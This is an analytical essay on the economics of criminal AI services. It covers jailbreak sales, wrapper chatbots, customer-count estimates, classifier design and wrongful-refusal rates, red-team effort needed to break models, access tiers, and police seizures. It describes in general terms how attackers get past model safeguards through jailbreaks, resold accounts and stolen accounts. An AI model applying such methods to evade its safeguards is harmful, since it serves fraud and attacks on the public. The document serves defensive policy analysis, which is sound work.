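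Herley and Florêncio explained the low prices with the economist George Akerlof's theory of the "market for lemons". Suppose used cars are worth anything from nothing to $10,000 to their owners and 50 percent more to buyers, who can't tell the cars apart. At a price of $8,000, owners will offer only cars that are worth up to $8,000 to them. The average car on offer is then worth $4,000 to its owner and $6,000 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $8,000. If the price falls to $6,000, owners withdraw the better cars, and buyers will pay only $4,500. This continues until nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

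Sellers who cheat, known as rippers, in effect impose a tax on each purchase. In one of Herley and Florêncio's examples, a card number costs $3.50, a working card yields $35 in fraud, and buyers want to double their money. Buyers must therefore expect an average of $7 per card, which means they expect only one card in five to work. If they buy 1,000 cards at that rate, honest sellers receive $700 and rippers receive $2,800. These numbers are illustrative, because none of the studies Herley and Florêncio reviewed had recorded a completed sale.

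Criminals can avoid this tax by dealing repeatedly with partners who deliver. Herley and Florêncio therefore expect an upper tier of organised gangs that operate out of sight and make most of the money, and a lower tier consisting of an open market of newcomers, people without connections and the rippers who cheat them. Lusthaus (2025) gives DarkSide and REvil as examples of the upper tier. These groups, which were behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya, were professional organisations whose members cooperated successfully on a large scale.

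The market for criminal chatbots has most of the features of a market for lemons. Buyers can't inspect the model before paying, sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, and refunds are unlikely. But sellers can offer free samples, and monthly subscriptions limit how much a buyer can lose. Some forums also hold the buyer's money until the seller delivers. These arrangements probably sustain some trade, though a jailbreak that works in a free sample may stop working within a week.

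### Why anyone would sell a working universal jailbreak cheaply

Someone with a universal jailbreak for a leading model could use it, sell it privately to a criminal group or report it for a bounty. Selling it to strangers for $10 looks like a poor choice, because every buyer can copy and resell the text, and heavier use makes the model maker more likely to notice. Like a stolen bank password, a jailbreak is worth most to someone who has it exclusively. A seller who wanted a steady income would do better to hide the jailbreak inside a wrapper and charge for access.

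The comparison with gold is imperfect because gold has about the same value to everyone, while a jailbreak is useful only to someone with a forbidden request. A hobbyist who enjoys beating safeguards but doesn't want to commit fraud might sell one for $10 or give it away. Sellers can also copy a jailbreak for free. Selling 500 copies at $10 each would bring in $5,000, which may be more than any private buyer would offer for a method that could fail within days.

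A low price makes it more likely that a jailbreak is narrow, will soon stop working, works only on weaker models or is available elsewhere for free, but it doesn't prove that the jailbreak is fake. Someone who has a universal jailbreak that keeps working has good reason to keep it off open forums, where researchers would find it.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

A working product also has to be worth using. Most internet users escape harm each year even though many neglect basic precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that this is because an attacker who targets many people has to make a profit across all the attempts, including the failures. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is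 worth.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states formally that the average gain per attempt must exceed the average cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into money. A mass phishing campaign can meet this condition because doubling the number of emails adds little to the cost. If an attack requires research on each victim, the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims.

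An attacker using such a method must pick targets well. Herley shows that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker needs a clue that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that targeted attacks pay only if a few people have most of the value and the attacker can see who they are.

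Stealing the money is often harder than getting access to it. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the money and send it on by a method that can't be reversed. According to Herley, a thief can use each mule only once or twice, and the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. Even large operations can earn little. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made $2.7 million.

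Many criminals therefore have little use for even an effective jailbreak, because it doesn't supply money mules. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) points out that buying services from specialists should make crime easier for beginners. But van Wegberg's later doctoral research found that aspiring cybercriminals still face many barriers, according to TU Delft's *Cybercriminals don’t simply buy their technology off the shelf*.

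### A rule for when to buy

These arguments can be combined into a simple rule. A rational offender buys a product if

q × V > p + s + r

Here q is the chance that the product works, and V is how much more a working product would earn or save the buyer than free alternatives would. The price is p, the cost of the time and effort spent finding the product is s, and the expected loss from being cheated or caught is r. Since q already accounts for products that never arrive, r covers only further losses, such as a seller stealing the buyer's data or the police obtaining the customer list.

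The only systematic evidence about q is from 2023. Lin and colleagues received seven of the ten services they paid for. Malicious code from the nine services they tested passed their checks about 35 percent of the time on average. Multiplying the two rates gives about a 24 percent chance that a given purchase will produce code that passes on a given request. A customer can repeat a failed request, so q for the product as a whole is probably between 0.24 and 0.7. With only ten purchases, the true delivery rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

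The table applies the rule to three buyers who are considering one month of a $100 chatbot. All the values are invented.

| Buyer | q | V | q × V | p | s | r | Total cost | Buys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill offender | 0.3 | $150 | $45 | $100 | $20 | $10 | $130 | No |
| Fraud group | 0.5 | $1,000 | $500 | $100 | $50 | $100 | $250 | Yes |
| Skilled intruder | 0.5 | $100 | $50 | $100 | $50 | $500 | $650 | No |

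The low-skill offender gains little because they struggle to turn the chatbot's answers into money. At these values they would pay at most $15, and two of the services launched in 2026, MessiahGPT and Kriminal.ai, have plans that cost less. The fraud group already has victims and a way to collect payments, so it benefits immediately from a tool that lets its staff contact more people. The skilled intruder can write a jailbreak or run an uncensored model, and has the most to lose if the seller records the names of targets.

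The fraud group's decision depends heavily on V. If an ordinary ChatGPT account can do most of the group's writing, V could easily fall below $500, and the group would no longer buy. Lin and colleagues note that the services cost $5 to $199, compared with $399 from a traditional malware vendor, but that saving matters only to someone who would otherwise have paid the vendor.

Buyers also act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. A novice who has read that WormGPT turns anyone into a hacker might put q at 0.8 and V at $1,000. Paying $130 for an expected gain of $800 would then seem sensible. Such beliefs could explain many of the leaked service's sales, even though it mostly repeated public articles. Herley and Florêncio warn that people who publicise exaggerated criminal profits attract more of the criminals they oppose. The same warning applies to exaggerated claims about criminal AI.

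The skilled intruder might still buy a different product. Suppose a private seller offers an exclusive jailbreak for $5,000, with q at 0.5, V at $20,000, and s and r at $500 each. The expected gain is $10,000 and the total cost is $6,000, so the intruder buys. A group missing from the customer lists of cheap chatbots could therefore still spend a lot on private sales.

### A rough count of paying customers

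The number of customers of criminal chatbots can be estimated as follows:

customers = services on sale × registered users per service × share who pay ÷ services bought per customer

The final division corrects for people who appear in several customer lists. The next table gives a low, central and high value for each input. Its last column shows the estimated number of customers as that input varies across its range and the others stay at their central values.

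| Input | Low | Central | High | Source | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services on sale | 6 | 16 | 27 | Low: services found since September 2025; central: Forescout; high: Dupont and colleagues | 300–1,350 |
| Registered users per service | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Low: Unit 42; central: assumption; high: Коммерсантъ | 200–1,600 |
| Share who pay | 1.4% | 5% | 15% | Low and high: Karami and colleagues; central: Коммерсантъ | 220–2,400 |
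| Services bought per customer | 3 | 2 | 1 | Assumption | 530–1,600 |

The low estimate is six services: WormGPT 4, Xanthorox, Apex AI, MessiahGPT, Luciferus and Kriminal.ai. The central estimate is 16, which is the 23 services Forescout collected in early 2025 minus the seven that seemed abandoned. The high estimate includes every malicious service named in the forum threads that Dupont and colleagues read, though some of these services may have closed or never existed.

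The central values give 800 customers. Using all the low values gives 14, which is too low because the leaked service alone had about 200. Using all the high values gives 16,200, but that requires every service to be as popular as the leaked one and to convert users into customers three times as well. If the errors in the four inputs are independent, they partly cancel out, and the range narrows to roughly 90 to 3,800. Since 90 is below the leaked service's 200, a reasonable range is 200 to 4,000 people.

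The share of users who pay is the most important uncertainty within these ranges, and its central value comes from a single leak. The estimated number of users could be even further off. If the alleged wormgpt.ai database is genuine and everyone in it paid, that site alone had about 19,000 customers, and the whole estimate is far too low. Customer databases include former customers, so the estimate counts everyone who has ever paid for a service now on sale. The number who pay in a given month is probably much smaller.

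Total spending seems modest. In the central case, 800 people make 1,600 purchases. At $50 to $100 per purchase, they spend $80,000 to $160,000, or more if many of them renew. Even 4,000 customers who each made two $100 purchases would spend only $800,000.

Adding up advertisements would give a much larger and less reliable figure. Herley and Florêncio criticise the security company Symantec for doing this with stolen cards. Symantec found card numbers on offer for a total of $163 million and estimated their potential worth at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio assumed that buyers took a quarter of the cards and doubled their money, which gave $82 million, and they considered even that too high.

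### The people this count misses

The estimate covers only customers of named criminal chatbots. It leaves out people who buy a single jailbreak prompt, hire a specialist or trade privately. It also leaves out buyers of stolen and resold access. Poison Claude alone had nearly 900 active users, more than the central estimate for all the chatbots together, though many of them probably had no forbidden requests. The estimate also excludes people seeking biological weapons and people who run uncensored models on their own computers, who often pay nobody.

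No source reports how skilled the paying customers are. Buyers on the open market are probably mostly inexperienced, since people with skills or trusted partners have less reason to deal with strangers. But offenders who can't program may still be very good at crime. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical ability matters less to a cybercrime business than organisation, administration and customer management. The best customer for a criminal chatbot may be a fraud group that is strong in these areas but has no programmer.

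News reports are a poor guide to attackers' skill. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, although many are very ordinary, and attribute this to the incentives of those involved. An estimate based on such reports would overstate the number of expert attackers.

### Six stages of a criminal business

The number of customers could change quickly if sellers found a way to expand. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercrime as entrepreneurship and sets out what a new crime needs to grow. Hughes and colleagues use this six-stage model to study criminal AI. The table applies it to the sale of jailbreaks and jailbroken models.

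| Stage | What it means | Jailbreak sales |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The technology and customers exist | Met: capable models, forums and cryptocurrency |
| Barriers to entry | Skills or resources a newcomer needs | Low: a wrapper needs only a prompt, a key and a website |
| Routes to scale | Ways to serve many more customers | Subscriptions and automated Telegram bots |
| Bottlenecks | Things that slow growth | Distrust, short-lived jailbreaks and revoked keys |
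| Weak defenders | Nobody stops the business effectively | Partly met: model makers respond, but many hosts don't |
| Saturation | Competition or scarcity ends growth | Many copycats and free alternatives |

Jailbreak sellers have passed the first three stages easily but seem stuck at the fourth. They can sign up thousands of users, as the leaked service did, but few of those users pay. Low barriers to entry make this worse because every new copycat or fraud gives buyers another reason to be suspicious.

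Sellers also have trouble paying for anything better. According to a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the model, criminals can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so they must fund new products from their profits. A seller who charges 200 customers $50 a month takes in $10,000 a month, which is too little to train a competitive model.

Saturation also affects the customers, who compete for the same victims and visitors when everyone can produce more scam messages or spam websites. Hughes and colleagues found romance scammers complaining that potential victims now talked to AI companions instead, and that people had become more suspicious of automated messages. Some forum users finished software with AI but couldn't make money from it. Others supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual work. If AI makes a scheme easier for everyone, each person running it may earn less,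 which would lower V and what they would pay for a jailbreak.

Attackers who earn little can still do a lot of harm. Herley and Florêncio compare a phisher who gets 100 passwords from a million emails with one who gets a single password. The second earns far less, but both place a similar burden on the companies that filter the emails and the people who read them.

### Whether capable agents would remove the bottlenecks

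The strongest objection to this reasoning is that it assumes crime takes a lot of human work, which AI agents are rapidly making cheaper. Hughes and colleagues describe an extreme scenario, the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which one person can buy a criminal gang "in a box" and use it to run attacks, manage servers and deal with victims with little help. They present it as a hypothetical upper limit, not a forecast.

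Cheaper work could make attacks that had required too much research on each victim profitable on a mass scale. In Herley's example, an attacker who needed one success in 20 attempts had to find a clue 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among others. If an agent cut the cost of each attempt to a hundredth and a successful attack still earned the same, one success in 2,000 would be enough. The clue would then need to be only five times as common, a smaller difference than a mammogram achieves.

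Some evidence already supports this. The data extortionist had Claude study victims' finances, which is part of choosing whom to attack and how much to demand. The dating-app studio had AI personas handle most of its conversations. AISI's December test suggests that breaking in could become cheap too.

Hughes and colleagues saw much less change on the forums. Up to July 2026, the agents that members discussed mostly did dull administrative work and ran bots. They expect even highly automated gangs to need some human labour and to compete for hijacked computers, hosting and ways to take payment. But their data ends several months before AISI's test, and the models in that test had their safeguards switched off. The forum data therefore can't show what criminals would do with such an agent if they could get one.

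AI agents will probably remove the bottlenecks in finding targets and breaking in before they solve the problem of collecting the money. That would help ransomware groups, whose victims pay in cryptocurrency, much more than thieves who empty bank accounts and would still need money mules.

The purchase rule suggests that if an unrestricted agent were worth $50,000 a month to such a group, a 10 percent chance of getting one that worked would justify spending up to $5,000, including search costs and an allowance for risk. The main customers would then be a small number of groups with a lot to spend, and we would learn almost nothing about them by counting subscribers to $50 chatbots.

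## How safeguards change the cost of misuse

A safeguard can deter buyers even if it can be broken. In the purchase rule, q × V > p + s + r, a good classifier lowers q, the chance that a jailbreak or wrapper works. It also makes new jailbreaks slower to find, so sellers must raise the price, p, or accept less profit. Bans and identity checks mainly add to the buyer's search costs, s, and expected losses, r. But these safeguards matter little if the buyer can easily get the same help elsewhere.

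### How a classifier learns what to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's basic method. Developers first write a "constitution", which lists permitted content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model then writes many requests and answers of each kind, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. The developers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second scores each answer while the main model is still writing it.

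If the rules turn out too broad, the developers can rewrite them, generate new examples and retrain. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026, after consulting experts inside and outside the company. The new version sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model, although it still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Anthropic's cybersecurity rules for Fable 5 sort uses into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block all "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware or hiding malware from antivirus programs. They also block "high-risk dual use" work that security professionals do every day, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. As a precaution, they block much "low-risk dual use" work, a category that includes finding flaws that other tools could find. They are meant to allow benign work such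 as debugging.

These rules exclude fraud and scams that don't involve malware, so a romance scammer may never encounter Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity safeguards. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects, but Anthropic doesn't say which.

### Wrongful blocks and missed misuse

A classifier scores each exchange, and the company blocks those that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

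Most blocked requests will be innocent even if the classifier rarely makes mistakes, because so few requests are malicious. Suppose that ten in every million requests are malicious and the classifier catches all ten. If it also blocks 0.38 percent of legitimate requests, which was the increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* measured, it will stop about 3,800 innocent requests. At 0.05 percent, it will stop about 500, or 50 for each malicious one. A company therefore can't ban everyone who triggers a classifier.

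Politics can also affect the size of the margin. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on it because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic found that every weaker model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also wrongly blocked more ordinary coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

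Anthropic then proposed a five-level scale for jailbreak severity. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily criminals can get it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero, however clever it is. A jailbreak sold for $10 would score high for availability but could still matter little. The scale would be more convincing if someone other than the model's maker did the scoring.

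Later Fable models block fewer cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of the company's coding tool should expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a further fall of about 60 percent with Fable 5.2. If the two figures are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16 percent as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did.

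Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust in Fable 5.2 as in Fable 5.1. Part of the earlier drop in blocks came from a rule change rather than better classifiers, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software flaws and Fable 5 mostly was not. Fewer blocks therefore don't always mean that the classifiers make fewer mistakes.

When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). This makes wrongful blocks less disruptive for legitimate users. But people seeking to misuse Fable can also get whatever help the older model will give, so the classifier denies them only the additional help Fable could have provided.

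### What the classifiers cost to run

The first generation of classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares that system with three newer designs. One replaces the separate input and output classifiers with a single classifier that evaluates the request and answer together. Another runs a lightweight check first and uses the more compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

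The production version uses a linear probe for the first check. The probe does a simple calculation on numbers the main model already computes, so it adds very little computing. As an illustration, if the probe sends 5 percent of exchanges to the second check, and that check adds 25 percent to the computing each one needs, average computing rises by 1.25 percent. The actual production system needed about a fortieth of the computing of the single-classifier design and refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

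OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology, followed by a reasoning model that decides whether the content is dangerous.

### How much work it takes to find a jailbreak

Companies red-team their safeguards by hiring or inviting people to attack them. In the first test of constitutional classifiers, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then put a more usable version online for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking it, and one found a universal jailbreak.

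The newer system did better. In about 1,700 hours of testing, participants made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The researchers counted only attempts by people whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5 percent of the time. Some participants may have used the programme for ordinary chats, and counting those would have made weaknesses look rarer.

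Independent tests are especially useful because a company can choose which results to publish. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) gives what is probably the same comparison in hours. Davies leads the institute's red team, which had by then broken every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a more recent result for OpenAI.

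Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort in money instead, estimating what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably.

| Date reported | Model | Help the testers sought | Effort or result | Source |
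|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed | Biological misuse | 5 hours | Davies |
| December 2025 | Unnamed | Other harmful content | 10 minutes | Davies |
| December 2025 | Unnamed models six months apart | Not specified | 10 minutes, then 7 hours | Davies |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT | Hacking | About 6 hours | The Star |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cybersecurity and other fields | No universal jailbreak found | Anthropic |
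| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chemical, biological or cyber attacks | Under $300 each | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Chemical, biological or cyber attacks | Neither broke | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |

These results show that protection varies greatly by subject and company, but they don't form a single trend because the testers, models and definitions of success differ. Davies found that a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. Companies seem to get strong safeguards by working on them, and a blocked user can switch to a company that has done less of that work. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

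Those hours are also how long experts took. A low-skill offender might need far longer or never succeed, and would risk a ban with each attempt. But they don't have to find the jailbreak themselves if someone else shares or sells it.

### What those hours mean for a seller

The value of a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find depends on how long it lasts and how many people share the cost. As a rough guide:

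cost per customer per month = hours to find a jailbreak × hourly pay × jailbreaks needed per month ÷ customers

In the table, we assume that an expert earns $100 an hour and that each jailbreak lasts about a week, so the seller needs four a month. The second column is for a service with 200 customers, about as many as the leaked service had, and the third is for a criminal group that doesn't share its jailbreak.

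| Hours to find one jailbreak | Monthly cost to each of 200 customers | Monthly cost to one group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $0.33 | $67 |
| 7 hours | $14 | $2,800 |
| 100 hours | $200 | $40,000 |
| 1,000 hours | $2,000 | $400,000 |

Increasing the time needed to find a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours improves security a lot, but a service that charges $50 a month could still cover the cost. At 100 hours, that subscription is no longer worth offering. A ransomware group that expected to gain $50,000 a month might still pay for 100 hours of work, but not for 1,000.

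The table probably understates the cost to the public service. When 200 people use the same jailbreak, the model maker is more likely to notice it. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. A private group may be able to use one jailbreak for months, which would make its costs lower than the table shows.

AI could also reduce the hours experts spend finding jailbreaks. If a criminal can run an automated search for a few hundred dollars, an expert's hourly pay no longer matters. FAR.AI's dollar figures may therefore stay useful longer than AISI's figures in hours.

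### The price of forbidden output as a gauge

Forum users complain that jailbreaks soon stop working, which is consistent with the laboratory results. Hughes and colleagues call this encouraging evidence that safeguards limit the growth of new harms. They also propose tracking the price of forbidden output to measure how well safeguards work, because a jailbreak's price should rise as it becomes harder to produce.

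Asking prices are a poor gauge of how strong safeguards are. WormGPT cost €60 to €100 a month in 2023, while MessiahGPT started at $8 in 2026. AISI's tests found that the best safeguards had become much stronger, although the lower price would suggest that safeguards had weakened considerably.

Jailbreak sellers compete with uncensored models, so they can't charge much more than it costs a customer to run one, however hard it is to jailbreak Fable. If open-weight models improve, prices may fall even while every closed model becomes more secure.

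Fraud can also cause prices to fall when safeguards improve. A stronger classifier makes more products fail, so buyers expect less from the next one and offer less for it. Under the purchase rule, the most a buyer will pay is q × V − s − r. If V is $200 and s and r are $10 each, a drop in q from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers that maximum from $100 to $40.

Prices can rise for unrelated reasons too, as they did for underground AI accounts in 2026, when demand for coding tools grew.

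A better measure would be the price per usable answer. Researchers could regularly buy the same few services, ask each a fixed set of questions, and divide the total spent by the number of usable answers. If ten $50 subscriptions produced 100 usable answers one year and 25 the next, the price per usable answer would rise from $5 to $20 while the advertised price stayed at $50.

Researchers would also need to put the same questions to a good open-weight model, because the useful figure is how much extra criminals pay for help they can't get from a free model. Even then, this measure would miss private sales, where the best jailbreaks are probably traded, and the researchers would be giving money to criminals. It could usefully supplement expert testing, particularly for cheap services, but not replace it.

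### Bans and identity checks

A ban mostly hurts people who use their own account and can't easily open another. They may give up, try another company's model or buy resold access. Some resellers replace banned accounts, so bans work better when companies can find all of a reseller's accounts at once.

Identity checks make it harder to build such a pool. They burden people in excluded countries, people who want to stay anonymous, and resellers who open accounts in bulk. These users can use false documents or the stolen account of someone who has already passed the check.

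These checks were still crude in June 2026, when an export control order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

Account reviews can also conflict with privacy. Some companies don't want Anthropic to keep their conversations, so its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let them store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review themselves. A careless company may miss a thief using its key, and Anthropic's reviewers would be less able to help.

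### Access tiers for professionals

Strict classifiers create legitimate demand for ways around them, because penetration testers and virologists need some of the same help as attackers. Companies try to meet this demand by giving vetted users a less restricted model. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

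Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security professionals. They accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

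Tiered access burdens legitimate users who can't prove who they are or what they do, such as students, independent researchers and small firms abroad. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of American organisations. People left out can use an older model, an open-weight model or a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. A few may buy a jailbreak, so a slow or narrow approval process can create customers for the underground market.

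Tiers make approved accounts more valuable to criminals. A thief who takes over a Mythos account may not need the jailbreak that an ordinary account would still require. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. At least one criminal has already tried to get access to an unreleased Claude model, so approved organisations are likely targets.

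Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a particular result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer can't ask the model for an exploit. A thief would get much less from such a product than from direct access to the model, but Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a patch.

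### Lawsuits, seizures and the lesson of the booters

Lawsuits and seizures target sellers, but they can also frighten customers, who learn that the police may have their payment records. Microsoft's action against Storm-2139 made suspected members turn on one another, but nobody has measured how much it reduced misuse or for how long.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured this for booters, the attack-for-hire sites whose customer records also leaked, by comparing police action with five years of attack data. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Taking down a single booter reduced attacks briefly, and broader action reduced them for longer. When Hack Forums closed its booter market in 2016, attacks fell for 13 weeks. After the FBI seized a group of sites and made arrests in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

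The next large operation had a shorter effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of seizures that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites in the first wave returned under new addresses, typically within a day. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, but for at most about six weeks, and the second wave had little effect. The returning sites did lose 80 to 90 percent of their visitors, and some operators left the business.

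Seizing an AI service would probably reduce misuse less than seizing a booter would. A booter's customers need a working attack network, which they can't easily replace themselves, while a chatbot's customers can download an uncensored model or return to an ordinary account. The seller of a wrapper can also reopen quickly and cheaply.

Seizures could still damage trust in the sellers. Customers who lose a subscription will be less willing to pay for the next one, and they can't easily tell whether a new site with the old name belongs to the same seller. This would affect novices most, because they rely on public advertisements and well-known names. Fraud groups with a regular supplier would lose some time, and skilled intruders with their own tools might not be affected.

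Police can also try to reach customers before they buy. From late 2017 to mid-2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran search advertisements warning young people that booters were illegal. *Booting the Booters* found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets continued to rise. Similar warnings might deter curious people searching for WormGPT, but would probably have little effect on organised fraud groups, which already know they are breaking the law.

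## Which attackers classifiers should be built to stop

Strict classifiers affect some buyers much more than others, and they also block legitimate users, so a model maker has to choose which attackers its strictest classifiers should target. The leading companies have prioritized people seeking mass-casualty weapons, although no known buyer of a jailbreak fits that description.

### A rule for comparing targets

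A simple rule estimates how much harm a classifier prevents in a year:

harm averted = N × b × (1 − s) × u × H

N is the number of people who try to misuse the model in a particular way, and b is the share of them that the classifier stops. A share s of the people it stops find an equally good substitute. AI help raises an attacker's chance of success by u, and a successful attack does harm H. Since u covers only what AI adds, the rule leaves out harm that the attacker would have caused anyway.

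All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Target | N | b | s | u × H | Harm averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 | $500 | $300,000 |
| Mass attack | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.001 × $10 billion | $21 million |
| Mass attack, if AI helps less | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.00001 × $10 billion | $210,000 |
| Sexual images of real people | 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 × $1,000 | $36 million |
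| Skilled intruders | 200 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 × $5 million | $10 million |

With these numbers, the classifier against mass attacks prevents 70 times as much harm as the one against fraud, even though 2,000 times as many people attempt fraud. If AI raises the chance of a successful mass attack by one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the fraud classifier prevents more harm. The two prevent equal amounts of harm when this increase, u, is about one in 70,000, which is far too small for any experiment to detect.

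Even a company that gives the larger value of u only a 10 percent chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the smaller value, should expect the classifier to avert about $2.3 million in harm, more than seven times the fraud figure. But this reasoning could justify almost any precaution if H is large enough, so a company also needs evidence that its model would help an attacker.

The rule exaggerates the benefit when blocked users find a substitute that is almost as good, because it treats them as if they had found nothing. It also leaves out the cost to legitimate users:

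net benefit = harm averted − F × c

Here F is the number of legitimate requests the classifier wrongly refuses and c is the average cost of each such refusal. If a classifier wrongly refuses 200,000 requests a year at $2 each, the total cost is $400,000. The fraud classifier would then have a net cost of $100,000. The classifier against mass attacks would still have a net benefit of $20.6 million with the larger u, but a net cost of $190,000 with the smaller one.

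The same calculation can help decide how cautious a classifier should be. Raising b from 0.6 to 0.8 for mass attacks would avert another $7 million in harm. If each wrongful refusal does $2 of harm, the change is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than 3.5 million of them. With the smaller u, the limit falls to 35,000. The $2 figure may be far too low when the person refused is a virologist whose work depends on the answer.

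### How a company argues that its safeguards are good enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model can give such help but argues that safeguards will keep attackers from getting it.

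*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical developer. It assumes the attacker is a novice acting alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts a project as an attempt only if it takes the novice more than two weeks.

Experts first write a set of requests that such an attacker would make. A red team tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how long this takes. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer then uses these times in a model of risk:

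annual risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average accounts for how long different attackers would keep trying. An attacker who needs r answers and can use Q a day would take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. The model's contribution is the difference between this risk and the risk if the developer had never released it.

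In an invented example, a novice needs 90 answers, can use three a day and loses 60 days to safeguards, so a 30-day project takes 90 days. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth would persist for 90, the safeguards stop four-fifths of those who would otherwise have finished, and b in the harm-averted rule would be 0.8. The UK AI Security Institute, several of whose researchers worked on the paper, considers this link between red-team results and risk estimates the paper's main contribution.

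In the example, the red team can also buy jailbreaks on the dark web, with as much money as a novice would have. The developer buys them too if the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend.

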